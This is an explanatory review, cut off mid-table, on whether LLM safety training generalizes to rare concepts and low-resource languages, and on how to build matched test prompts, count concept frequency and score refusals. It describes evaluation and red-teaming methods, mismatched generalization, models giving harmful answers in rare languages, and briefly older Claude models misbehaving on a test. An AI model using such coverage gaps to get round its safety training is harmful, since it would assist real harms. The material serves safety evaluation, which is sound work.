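# Does safety training generalize equally to frequent and long-tail concepts?

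## Common and rare concepts, and what safety training teaches

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, and repeats. Developers train the model in two stages. Pretraining supplies most of what it knows. Post-training uses far less text and turns a model that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. Its examples cover some languages, names and topics densely and others hardly at all, and researchers have two different expectations about how the model behaves where examples are scarce or missing.

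### From pretraining to safety training

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in a very large body of text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) report in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* that the text for OLMo 3, a family of models whose makers publish all their training data, contains about 7.4 trillion tokens. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, so it does not directly train the model to decline requests.

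Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People or another model write demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the answers. In preference training, which comes next, the model produces several answers to a prompt, a person or a scoring model judges which are better, and training raises the probability of those answers. Developers do this by reinforcement learning on a reward score, or by direct preference optimization, which learns from the compared answers without a separate reward model. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 went through all of these in turn, and Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined it at each stage in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Safety training uses the same methods. *DANGERLENS* (2026) describes it as demonstrations and preference optimization that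 teach a model "to refuse, redirect, or otherwise avoid harmful assistance".

That phrase covers two behaviours. A refusal declines the request. A safe completion answers as far as the developer's policy permits, for instance with a broad account of how car thieves work and none of the operational detail. OpenAI trained its o3 model on refusals and GPT-5 on safe completions, a change that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain. Their demonstrations teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. The reinforcement stage then scores every answer from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is the product:

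*r* = *h* × *s*

A severe violation sets *s* to zero, and helpfulness then cannot raise the reward. A refusal that directs the user to something useful can still score well. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with each method. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and was about as safe as the other model on openly malicious ones.

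Whether training targets the prompt or the answer could matter for rare concepts. Refusal training teaches a model to classify prompts, and an unfamiliar name in a prompt may give no sign of danger. A reward on the answer at least applies to text where the danger is explicit. But Yuan and colleagues broke their results down by the user's intent, so their comparison doesn't show whether the advantage holds for rare names.

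### The long tail

Some words, names and topics appear in text far more often than others. The usual first approximation is a Zipf distribution, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank *r*, so that *f*(*r*) = *f*(1)/*r*.

Suppose a corpus mentions one million different names and the most common appears a million times. The second most common then appears 500,000 times, the hundredth 10,000 times, the hundred-thousandth ten times, and the last once. The top hundred names account for about 36% of all mentions. The rarest 900,000 names appear fewer than ten times each and together make up about 16% of mentions. This large group of rare items is called the long tail.

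Real training text has the same general shape. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web-scale corpora as following steep power laws, a family that includes Zipf's law. Mozafari and Piryani's team counted people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the OLMo text and found a long tail for all five types. The facts at the very end of the tail occur exactly once, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls them monofacts.

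### What frequency does to factual knowledge

Language models answer factual questions less accurately when the facts are rare in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions and counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model whose training text is public, got about 25% right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who answered one set of questions with the background text in front of them did best on the rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that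 had lost many documents, so frequency is probably a cause of the difference in accuracy.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar relation in 34 models that connect images with text. Across 4,029 concepts, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency (*a* + *b* log *f*), so each tenfold increase in examples produced about the same gain.

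Those models are old, and newer ones have more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured storage separately from recall. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing name or date, and as known only if the model also answered ordinary questions about it, forwards and in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% from the least-viewed. Reasoning before answering narrowed that 21-point gap to about 12 points.

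Page views are only a proxy for pretraining frequency, and a poor one for rare entities. Mozafari and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.76 between views and counted frequency across all their entities, but only 0.10 among the 200 rarest of each type. Facts on Wikipedia are also fairly prominent. To look further into the long tail, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, used web documents that standard quality filters discard. They wrote 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, so a complete answer needs both accounts. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both on 52% of questions and failed outright on only 2.4%, while Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters failed outright on 52%. Models gave both accounts more often when more documents supported the less common one, though Pan and colleagues had to count those documents in a public corpus because most developers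 do not disclose their training data.

An entity's popularity does not improve recall equally in every model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) used the number of Wikidata statements about an entity as a proxy for its popularity. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 for the least popular entities to 0.47 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed near 0.09.

A fact can therefore be rare without being unknown to a strong model. Frontier models have often stored rare facts and produce them when the prompt is worded the right way, or after enough reasoning. There is no obvious reason why hazardous facts should be an exception.

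Post-training can also affect common and rare material unevenly. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tried to make models forget selected facts and found frequent facts harder to remove. They trained small models on invented biographies, some repeated ten times as often as others, and then trained the models to unlearn answers to questions about these people. In one such model, question answering collapsed for both groups, but its score for completing the original biographies stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent group. The exception was the method nearest to refusal training, which taught the model to reply that it did not know. It changed the reply without removing the knowledge, and biography completion stayed above 98% in both groups.

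### What can be rare, and in which text

A request can be unusual in its language, in the concept or name it mentions, or in the kind of harm it seeks. A request in Yoruba for help with a burglary uses a rare language but seeks a common kind of harm. In an English request for insults about a small ethnic group, only the group's name is rare. A request can also use everyday English and familiar concepts but seek a harm that few policies list, such as gradually taking control of an elderly relative's affairs.

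The last case is easy to overlook because the wording looks ordinary. OpenAI's safe-completion pipeline assumes that every safety-related prompt belongs to a category with a written specification, so a harm that fits no category has no specification to train on. A model may handle one kind of rarity well and another badly, so a good result for rare languages is weak evidence of how it handles rare names.

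A concept can be rare in the pretraining data, in the safety-training data, or in both. Suppose a developer drew 10,000 safety examples from the imaginary corpus above, in proportion to mentions. The most common name would get about 700 of them, while the hundred-thousandth most common would have less than a 1% chance of appearing at all. Safety data drawn this way would have the same long tail as the corpus, but many of the rare names would be missing entirely.

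However, developers choose safety examples by looking for danger. A particular nerve agent may appear on few web pages but in many safety examples, while a popular household product that could be misused may appear all over the web but in no safety examples. Frequency in pretraining affects what the model can say about a concept, while coverage, the share of possible inputs that the safety examples represent, affects whether the model has been trained to refuse when it should. A tester who measures only one of these can easily attribute the other's effect to it.

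### Two rival predictions

On the shared-mechanism view, a model learns one general notion of harm during pretraining, and safety training ties refusal to that notion. Web text contains many warnings, laws, crime reports and moral arguments, and *AlphaAlign* (2025) credits pretraining on such text with giving models a latent "safety understanding", a capacity to tell harmful content from benign. If refusal depends on that capacity, it should work wherever the model understands the input.

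According to the coverage view, a model learns to refuse requests that resemble its training examples. The view goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023), which coined the term "mismatched generalization" for when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its narrower safety training does not cover.

The first case is a concept that the model knows well but that safety training never covered, such as an industrial chemical it can describe in detail. The shared-mechanism view predicts the same harmful refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that the model declines) as for a more famous, equally dangerous chemical. The coverage view predicts a lower rate, and competent answers to the requests that the model doesn't decline. This case is the worrying one, and it is also where the two views disagree most clearly.

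The two views are harder to tell apart when the model barely knows a concept. The shared-mechanism view then also predicts missed refusals, because a model that does not know what a substance is cannot judge whether a request about it is harmful, unless the rest of the sentence reveals its purpose. The model's answer will probably be vague or wrong. On the coverage view, the response depends on the words around the name. If they resemble the training examples, the model refuses, and it may also refuse harmless questions about the same substance, which raises the false refusal rate. If they do not, it gives a poor answer. Since both views allow for missed refusals here, a low refusal rate on a barely known concept is little help in deciding between them. A rise in false refusals would count somewhat in favour of the coverage view.

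Both views can also be partly true. *AlphaAlign* itself argues that models have the general understanding, and that supervised fine-tuning often teaches brittle habits on top of it, such as reacting to alarming keywords. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) takes a related position on languages with little text. It argues that harmful prompts in these languages still separate from harmless ones along a harmfulness direction in the model's internal activations, but the model does not refuse the harmful ones.

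Work on model internals provides some of the better support for the shared-mechanism view. Orgad and colleagues located the parameters that most helped a model produce one type of harmful answer, such as malware, and set them to zero. Harmful answers of other types, such as hate speech, also fell substantially, even though they zeroed at most about 0.001% of all parameters. But the shared parameters they found are for producing harmful text, and the pruned models could still recognize harmful requests, so the result is weaker evidence about whether recognition is equally general.

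Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied how three models recognize harm. They took the internal signal for each of 11 kinds of harm, subtracted the part common to all, and added the remainder to the model's processing of harmless prompts. For hate and adult content, the remainder alone made harmless instructions register as harmful. For several other kinds, it had almost no effect. The three models have a general signal for harm, but they also have separate signals for some kinds of harm.

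Behavioural evidence is also mixed, and it covers new tasks and wordings without measuring how often concepts appeared in pretraining. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents that had learned to respect an allowance similar to a spending limit also respected it when it was phrased differently and when it applied to each account separately. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), by contrast, safe behaviour was considerably harder to transfer to new tasks than unsafe behaviour, although models learned to imitate a safe or an unsafe teacher about equally well on the training tasks. This study used simulated drone flight and office software.

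*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes from one project at Anthropic. Training older Claude models on scenarios close to a test raised their scores on that test but did not improve their results on separate audits, which largely fits the coverage view. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a task rather unlike the test, cut the models' own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

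## Counting frequency and writing matched prompts

The shared-mechanism and coverage views differ most clearly on concepts that a model learned well in pretraining but that its safety training left out. To find such concepts, a tester has to count how often each candidate appears in the pretraining text and in the safety data. The tester then has to write prompts that are nearly identical except for the concept.

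Cheese recipes can serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous requests. Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline all requests for them. Cheddar represents a well-known hazard, and gamalost, an old Norwegian cheese made from soured skimmed milk, represents an obscure one.

### Counting names in an open corpus

For a single name, the natural measure of frequency is the number of documents that mention it. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) describe WIMBD, a tool that finds this number using an index from words to the documents that contain them. They applied it to ten English corpora. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025) used WIMBD to look up concepts in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of about three trillion tokens. They compared each concept's count with how reliably models declined questions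 about it.

A document count includes a page only once even if it repeats a name 500 times, which is usually what a tester wants. But it counts copies of the page separately. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, another open corpus, were duplicates. If a model's training data includes 200 copies of one page about gamalost, the name appears in 200 documents, but they contain only one description of the cheese. For rare names, it helps to open a sample of the matches and count the distinct texts.

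*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) presents a search engine that counts occurrences of a phrase instead of documents containing it. The engine sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. It then calculates the count from the positions of the first and last occurrences. Each count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

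The engine can also count how often two terms occur near each other. The default maximum distance is 100 tokens, which users can raise to 1,000, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*. For their unlearning experiments, Krishnan and colleagues counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital occurred together within 200 tokens of Dolma text. They sorted the pairs into three groups of equal size, and the median count in the top group was at least 100 times that in the bottom group. Pair counts suit requests that depend on a connection between two terms. A model's training data might mention gamalost mostly on restaurant menus, so the number of times the name occurs near "curd" or "mould" is a better guide than its total count to whether the model could explain the recipe.

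Pair counts can also make a common item look rare. When a term has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram estimates the total from 50,000 random documents, and the estimate for a pair of everyday words such as "birds" and "oil" can be zero. A tester who sorted concepts by count would rank that pair among the rarest. The output marks such counts as approximate, and users can raise the limit to 500,000. The engine also matches whole tokens, so it can miss a name with different capitalization or an attached hyphen, which may split into other tokens.

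All these tools count strings of letters, and a string's count can differ from how often the concept appears. Gamalost is also spelled gammelost and gammalost, so a search for one spelling misses the others. Infini-gram accepts several alternatives joined by OR, which solves the problem if the tester knows the aliases. The count for "cheddar" is too high because the word is also the name of a village in Somerset and slang for money. The tester can roughly correct this by reading 100 random matches and, if 80 of them concern cheese, multiplying the count by 0.8.

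It also matters whether the count for a broad concept includes the narrower concepts under it. Vasisht and colleagues included them, so a count for "cheese" would have covered every mention of cheddar. This is sensible for estimating how much text about a subject a model was trained on, but it makes broad concepts look frequent almost automatically. An apparent effect of frequency may then be an effect of breadth. Comparing concepts of the same breadth, such as one cheese with another, avoids this problem.

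### Languages, and models with closed data

Researchers can't count a language by searching for a string, and developers seldom publish the mix of languages in their training text. Researchers therefore estimate a language's frequency from its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* used these shares to sort its 23 languages into three groups: high-resource (more than 1% of the archive, such as English and Polish), medium-resource (0.1–1%, such as Hindi and Korean), and low-resource (below 0.1%, such as Swahili and Yoruba).

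The proxy is reasonable for comparing many languages across several closed models, but it is a poor guide to any one model's training data because developers filter the archive, add other sources and repeat some languages more than others. The tiers are also coarse. A language with 0.09% of the archive and one with 0.001% are both low-resource, although the first has 90 times as much text.

Tiers with the same name can also measure different things. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) classify Swahili as mid-resource based on the number and variety of datasets a developer could find for it, though they acknowledge that its Common Crawl share puts it in the lowest tier. Their criterion is closer to a measure of coverage than of pretraining frequency, so a tester who mixes the two definitions confuses the two variables under study.

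For closed models, even single names can't be counted in the training data, so the only option is to count them in another corpus. Vasisht and colleagues compared Dolma counts with the behaviour of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and four other models, none of which is known to have been trained on Dolma. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a larger substitute, an index of 46 terabytes of internet text. Its online version includes a Common Crawl index from 2025, which helps with names too recent for older corpora.

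A stand-in corpus measures how common a name is on the open web, but it omits licensed books, private data and text written by other models. Its counts are probably accurate enough to show that cheddar is more common than gamalost, but probably not to rank two obscure cheeses. A careful tester would count in two or three corpora, keep only the items that fall in the same frequency group in all of them, and leave a wide gap between the groups.

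### Counting the safety examples

Safety training uses far less text than pretraining. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports the amounts for one open model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2: 4,575 billion tokens in pretraining, 34 billion in an intermediate stage, and 1.6 billion in post-training. Post-training supplied about one token in 2,900, so a search of all the training text mostly measures pretraining.

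Krishnan and colleagues left their OLMo model's fine-tuning text out of their frequency counts because the counts from Dolma swamped it. That was defensible for their question, which was how hard it is to remove a fact. Leaving it out would be a mistake in a study of refusal, because the model learned to refuse from that text. The fine-tuning text is also easy to search, since its 1.6 billion tokens come to a few gigabytes, which a tester can download.

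*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) lists the datasets used at each training stage of several OLMo 2 models. It also covers two versions of Llama 3 that have open post-training data but closed pretraining data. For these Llama 3 versions, a tester can count the safety examples exactly but must estimate how often a concept appears in pretraining.

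Most post-training text has nothing to do with safety. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) breaks down Dolci-Instruct-DPO, an open set of preference pairs for OLMo 3. Of about 260,000 pairs, 26,706 concern safety and 6,500 are multilingual. The safety prompts average 54 tokens and total about 1.4 million. The phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2.35 million times in RedPajama, or 1.7 times per million tokens. If safety prompts resembled web text, the phrase would appear in them two or three times. Most long-tail names would not appear at all, so for them the count in the safety data shows little more than whether a name is present.

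When counting how often a name appears, the tester should count refusals separately from answers, because open safety datasets contain harmless prompts too. *WildGuard* (2024), for example, supplies 86,759 training items that span harmful and harmless requests. Training on fifty refusals to give a cheddar recipe has a different effect from training on fifty answers about cheddar's history.

The prompts a developer collects can also differ from the examples used to train the model. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops a harmful prompt if the system fails to generate an acceptable refusal for it. The paper's remedies are to try again with stronger steering or to attach a generic refusal from another prompt. Without such a step, the prompts that are hardest to refuse are the most likely to be dropped.

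The total count for a collection can hide parts with almost no data. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets language by language and found no natively written material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. More of the datasets included Swahili than French, but several of the Swahili ones reused the same tweets. One contained 101,014 labelled items taken from three collections already in the audit, and counting them again would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data.

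Counting only exact matches also understates coverage. On the coverage view, an example that declines a Camembert recipe may well teach a model to decline similar requests for brie. A fuller count would record whether the safety data contain the concept's name, other items of the same type, and the same form of request.

A test that counts only pretraining frequency can't distinguish the two views, because names that are rare on the web tend to be missing from safety data as well. Suppose a model wrongly supplies 5% of recipes for famous cheeses and 10% for obscure ones. The gap could arise because the model did not recognize the obscure names as cheeses, as the shared-mechanism view allows, or because the safety examples never mentioned them, as the coverage view holds.

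The useful items are those that are high in one count and low in the other. Suppose the developer's examples mention cheddar and gamalost but never brie. Comparing brie with cheddar varies coverage while keeping pretraining frequency roughly the same, and comparing gamalost with cheddar varies frequency while keeping coverage roughly the same. A higher failure rate for brie than for cheddar would favour the coverage view, provided that the examples also leave out cheeses similar to brie.

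Few commercial developers publish their safety data, so this comparison is mostly limited to people who use open models or do the training themselves. Vasisht and colleagues trained models to decline questions about harmless topics, such as rivers, so they knew every example their models were trained on.

### Writing the matched prompts

With the items chosen, the tester puts a common and a rare one into the same request and gives each a harmless twin. For the imaginary cheese rule, one matched set looks like this:

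| | Common item | Rare item |
|---|---|---|
| Request the model should decline | Explain step by step how to make cheddar at home. | Explain step by step how to make gamalost at home. |
| Harmless twin | Write a short history of cheddar. | Write a short history of gamalost. |
| Knowledge check | What is cheddar, and where does it come from? | What is gamalost, and where does it come from? |

The two items in each pair should be equally dangerous. The cheese rule forbids all recipes equally, but some real hazards are more dangerous than others, and a model may be right to treat those more strictly. People who do not know the frequency counts should rate how much harm a full answer would do, and the tester should drop pairs whose ratings differ.

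The wording around the item should not reveal that the request is harmful. If the template asked how to make the cheese "without the inspectors finding out", a model could decline without any information about gamalost. Real requests often contain such hints, so these prompts are worth including as a separate group, but they provide little evidence about how the model responds to the name itself.

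The harmless twins in the table keep the item and change the request, so they show whether the model has started to refuse anything that mentions gamalost. Another design keeps the request and changes the item, for instance by asking for a yoghurt recipe, to show whether the model reacts to the wording of the request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used this design on a large scale. A language model replaced the words that made a prompt harmful with labelled slots, then filled the slots with harmful or harmless items.

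It is hard to write a harmless version of a harmful prompt. When safety experts reviewed a sample of those prompts in 11 languages, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some of the softened versions still read as harmful. If a model declines one of these, the test would record a false refusal even though the model may be behaving well.

The knowledge check distinguishes a model that understood a request but failed to refuse it from one that didn't understand it. Vasisht and colleagues asked each model to answer True or False to whether one concept was a type or instance of another. Because the pairs they asked about were related, a model that tends to answer True would pass. Mixing in false statements fixes this, and asking several questions reduces the effect of luck, since a model that guesses gets five out of five right only 3% of the time.

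A failed check does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge either. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models have often stored rare facts that they can't recall when asked directly, so the tester should let the model reason and should word the question in more than one way. The check belongs in a separate conversation, because asking what gamalost is would prime the model for the request that follows. The tester can then report failures separately for the items that the model recognized.

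### How many prompts a test needs

Small differences in failure rates take more prompts than testers might expect. Say the true rates are 5% for common items and 10% for rare ones. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of seeing one where none exists. The usual formula for two independent groups gives the number of prompts in each:

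*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.10, the result is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per group. The tester would expect about 22 failures on common items and 43 on rare ones. With 100 prompts per group, the test would detect the same difference only about a quarter of the time.

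The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 prompts per group. A few dozen would reveal a gap as wide as the one in the 23-language study, where models declined 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 44% in low-resource ones. A small test that finds no difference therefore rules out only a large gap.

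Several published test sets fall short of 430. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones. Onuoha and colleagues report that the Swahili part of MultiJail has 315 prompts. They also report that the Hausa part of TukaBench has 300 in its public release, although the TukaBench paper describes 986. One set of Hausa probes has 14.

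It is tempting to make up the number with paraphrases. But a model that declines one wording of a request will probably decline the next, so the second answer adds little information. If each request comes in *m* versions and the outcomes for versions of the same request have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* prompts are worth only

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Take 43 requests with ten wordings each, 430 prompts in all. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 78. If every wording always gets the same result, they are worth 43. Sampling several answers to one prompt has the same limitation.

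Large template-based datasets need the same correction. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 original prompts into 216,486 in 60 languages. Each original has up to 15 harmful versions per language, which gives up to 3,000 harmful prompts in each language. If results for versions of the same original had a correlation of 0.5, those 3,000 would be equivalent to 375 independent prompts. The true figure may be higher because many versions name different items and are less alike than paraphrases, but they all still come from 200 underlying requests.

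For a study of rare concepts, the number of concepts matters most. Ten obscure cheeses in 43 templates also make 430 prompts, but they are still a sample of ten cheeses, and one name that gets atypical responses can shift the whole result. It is better to use many names with a few templates each, and to resample whole names when calculating the margin of error. Matching helps somewhat, because the tester can compare the common and rare item within each template. If some templates draw more refusals regardless of the item, this comparison removes part of the noise, and 430 is then a cautious figure.

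### Translated or native prompts

To test a model in a rare language, testers can translate English prompts or have speakers write new ones. Translation keeps the request the same, so it suits measuring how the language itself affects refusal, but the effects of a bad translation can be mistaken for effects of the language. Onuoha and colleagues point to a project that used the same process to translate safety policies into Hausa and Swahili. The Swahili text scored 93 for translation quality, while the Hausa text scored 66, below the project's own threshold. If a model did worse on the Hausa material, testers couldn't tell whether the cause was the language's rarity or the poor translation.

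Translated prompts also keep their English subject matter. Someone writing in Hausa may ask about a local group, insult or medicine that a translated benchmark doesn't include. Prompts originally written in a language are therefore better for estimating the risk to people who use it. But they differ from the English prompts in topic, severity and style as well as language, so a gap in results between the two sets could have several causes.

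Neuwinger and colleagues translated each prompt template and filled it once with general items and once with local ones. Both versions share a template, so comparing them shows roughly how the local reference affects a model's answers. Local references can raise or lower the rate of unsafe answers. Apertus 8B, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 10.1% of the general versions and 12.2% of the local ones, while Llama 3.3 went from 5.3% to 2.6%. *AfriGuard* (2026) pairs prompts in ten African languages with English translations, so testers can give a model the same request in both languages.

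Whichever method a tester picks, the dataset should record who wrote each prompt and, separately, whether a native speaker checked it. Onuoha and colleagues found translated prompts that native speakers had carefully corrected, and natively written prompts that no second speaker had reviewed. They also found that some supposedly native material had been machine-translated from English.

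## Scoring the answers without mistaking confusion for safety

After the model answers the matched prompts, the tester has to label the answers. The harmful refusal rate is the obvious score, but it is ambiguous for rare items because some answers neither decline the request nor help with it. This happens when the model misunderstands the question or can't write a coherent reply. Counting these answers as refusals makes the model look safest where it is least competent, while counting them as compliance makes a confused model look dangerous.

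### A perfect refusal rate in Hausa

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, ran into this problem in Hausa, a major West African language. They gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. Google's Gemini judged the answers. It labelled answers to harmful prompts as safe or unsafe and answers to harmless prompts as helpful, partial or refused, and it rated the language quality of every answer as high, medium or low.

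Before any extra training, the model had a refusal rate of 100%. But Gemini rated 96.2% of these refusals low in quality and only 0.4% high. The paper also reports that the model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. That figure is one minus a helpfulness score of 0.256, which gives partial answers half credit, so it is not strictly a share of answers. The reported false refusal rate was only 9.6%, which suggests that the model usually failed at harmless requests without declining them. (The two figures must rest on different counts. If Gemini had labelled only 9.6% of answers refused, half credit for the rest would put the helpfulness score above 0.45.)

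Any answer to a harmful prompt that Gemini labelled safe counted as a refusal, even if the model had not refused. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model described the shop in broken Hausa, and the paper's appendix marks this answer as "no refusal". A model that can barely write a language will rarely write anything harmful in it, and Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model's weak Hausa had been mistaken for safety.

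They then trained the model on translated examples from an English safety dataset. People had corrected 3,000 of the translations, and another 7,000 came straight from Google Translate. The team used supervised fine-tuning first and direct preference optimization (DPO) second:

| Training | Refusal rate, harmful prompts | Refusals of high or medium quality | False refusal rate | Helpfulness score |
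|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4% | 9.6% | 0.256 |
| Fine-tuning, 3,000 examples | 100% | 32% | 40.5% | 0.180 |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 100% | 45% | 24.5% | 0.260 |
| The same with DPO, 3,000 | 100% | 5–6% | 11.0% | 0.255 |
| The same with DPO, 10,000 | 100% | 5–6% | 11.0% | 0.235 |

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse in readable Hausa, but it also made the model decline many more harmless requests. The larger, rougher dataset gave better results than the corrected one alone. Lemofouet and colleagues interpret the DPO rows as a gain in precision, with the model learning when to refuse but becoming less fluent. However, those rows are almost identical to the untrained model's row, and the sample answers after DPO are incoherent and contain no refusal. A simpler explanation is that DPO undid most of what fine-tuning had taught. The refusal rate is 100% in every row, so it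 can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The study also relied on one small model and one judge, and no native speakers checked the labels.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tested the same Qwen model but instructed its judge to count garbled answers as non-refusals. The model refused 28.8% of harmful prompts across six low-resource languages. The scoring rule could easily account for much of the gap between 28.8% and 100%, but it may not account for all of it, because the prompts were different and the six languages did not include Hausa.

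### Four outcomes instead of two

A tester can avoid the problem by giving confused answers a label of their own. Under the imaginary rule against cheese recipes, a request for a gamalost recipe could have four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Informed refusal | Declines to give the recipe, and knows what gamalost is |
| Safe help | Explains the cheese's history or where to buy it, but not how to make it |
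| Incomprehension | Describes a Norwegian village, writes gibberish, or says that it does not understand |
| Harmful help | Gives a workable recipe, with or without a warning |

The tester should look for harmful help first, since an answer can include an apology and still contain the recipe. A bare "I can't help with that" is harder to classify because it does not show whether the model recognized the name, but the knowledge check described earlier can. If the model fails the check, the words around the name probably triggered the refusal, and it belongs under incomprehension. A fluent recipe that would not produce cheese belongs there too. The tester should still mark these failed recipes, because a later model with more knowledge of gamalost might produce one that works.

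*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) used similar categories. The researchers gave ten models harmful requests and web pages that would assist with them, then audited the answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful. When four small models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of their non-harmful answers were refusals. In another 79.2%, the answer was unusable or the model claimed to have trouble with the language. In four commercial models, refusals made up 81% of the non-harmful answers in Igbo and 91% in Swahili. A model assigned these labels too, and no one checked them against human labels.

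Confusion can also make a model look safer over time or across languages. When Nawal and colleagues translated the requests into four lower-resource languages, the small models' rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%. Refusals stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The team had separately asked the models to state the purpose of each request. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, the rate of harmful answers was about the same in English (68%) and the other languages (71%) when the models understood the request, but it fell from 64% to 54% when they did not.

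Confusion is not always this common. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 61 model configurations in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They checked answers from xAI's Grok models in English and three lower-resource languages and classed only 2.2% as incomprehension. Removing those answers changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point. Confusion seems to distort results mainly for weak models and poorly supported languages. Rare names in English may still confuse strong models, but neither study tested this.

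### Refusal selectivity

The four labels also apply to the harmless twins, where safe help is the right outcome and any refusal is a false one. Refusal selectivity combines the two sets of prompts into one number:

selectivity = harmful refusal rate − false refusal rate

In the 23-language study, three models refused an average of 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.8% of harmless ones in the low-resource languages. Their selectivity, the difference between these two rates, was 34.1 percentage points. A model that refuses either every prompt or none has a selectivity of zero.

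Selectivity should appear alongside the two refusal rates, because very different models can have the same score. A model that refused 90% of harmful prompts and 55.9% of harmless ones would also score 34.1, but it would be much less useful to its users. The score also doesn't measure how the first model responded to the 56.1% of harmful prompts it didn't refuse. Those responses could be anything from detailed instructions to gibberish.

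Any mistake in the labels also affects selectivity. The untrained Hausa model could hardly write Hausa, yet it scores 100 − 9.6 = 90.4 points, better than the 75.5 scored by the version fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. To prevent this, the harmful refusal rate should include only informed refusals.

### Separating a safety gap from a capability gap

A model may answer fewer questions about rare items because it knows less about them. This is a capability gap. It may also be less likely to decline dangerous questions about them, which is a safety gap. The harmless twins measure the capability gap, so comparing them with the harmful prompts can expose the safety gap. The figures below are invented and show the share of prompts to which three models give a usable answer:

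| Invented model | Harmful, common item | Harmful, rare item | Harmless, common item | Harmless, rare item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
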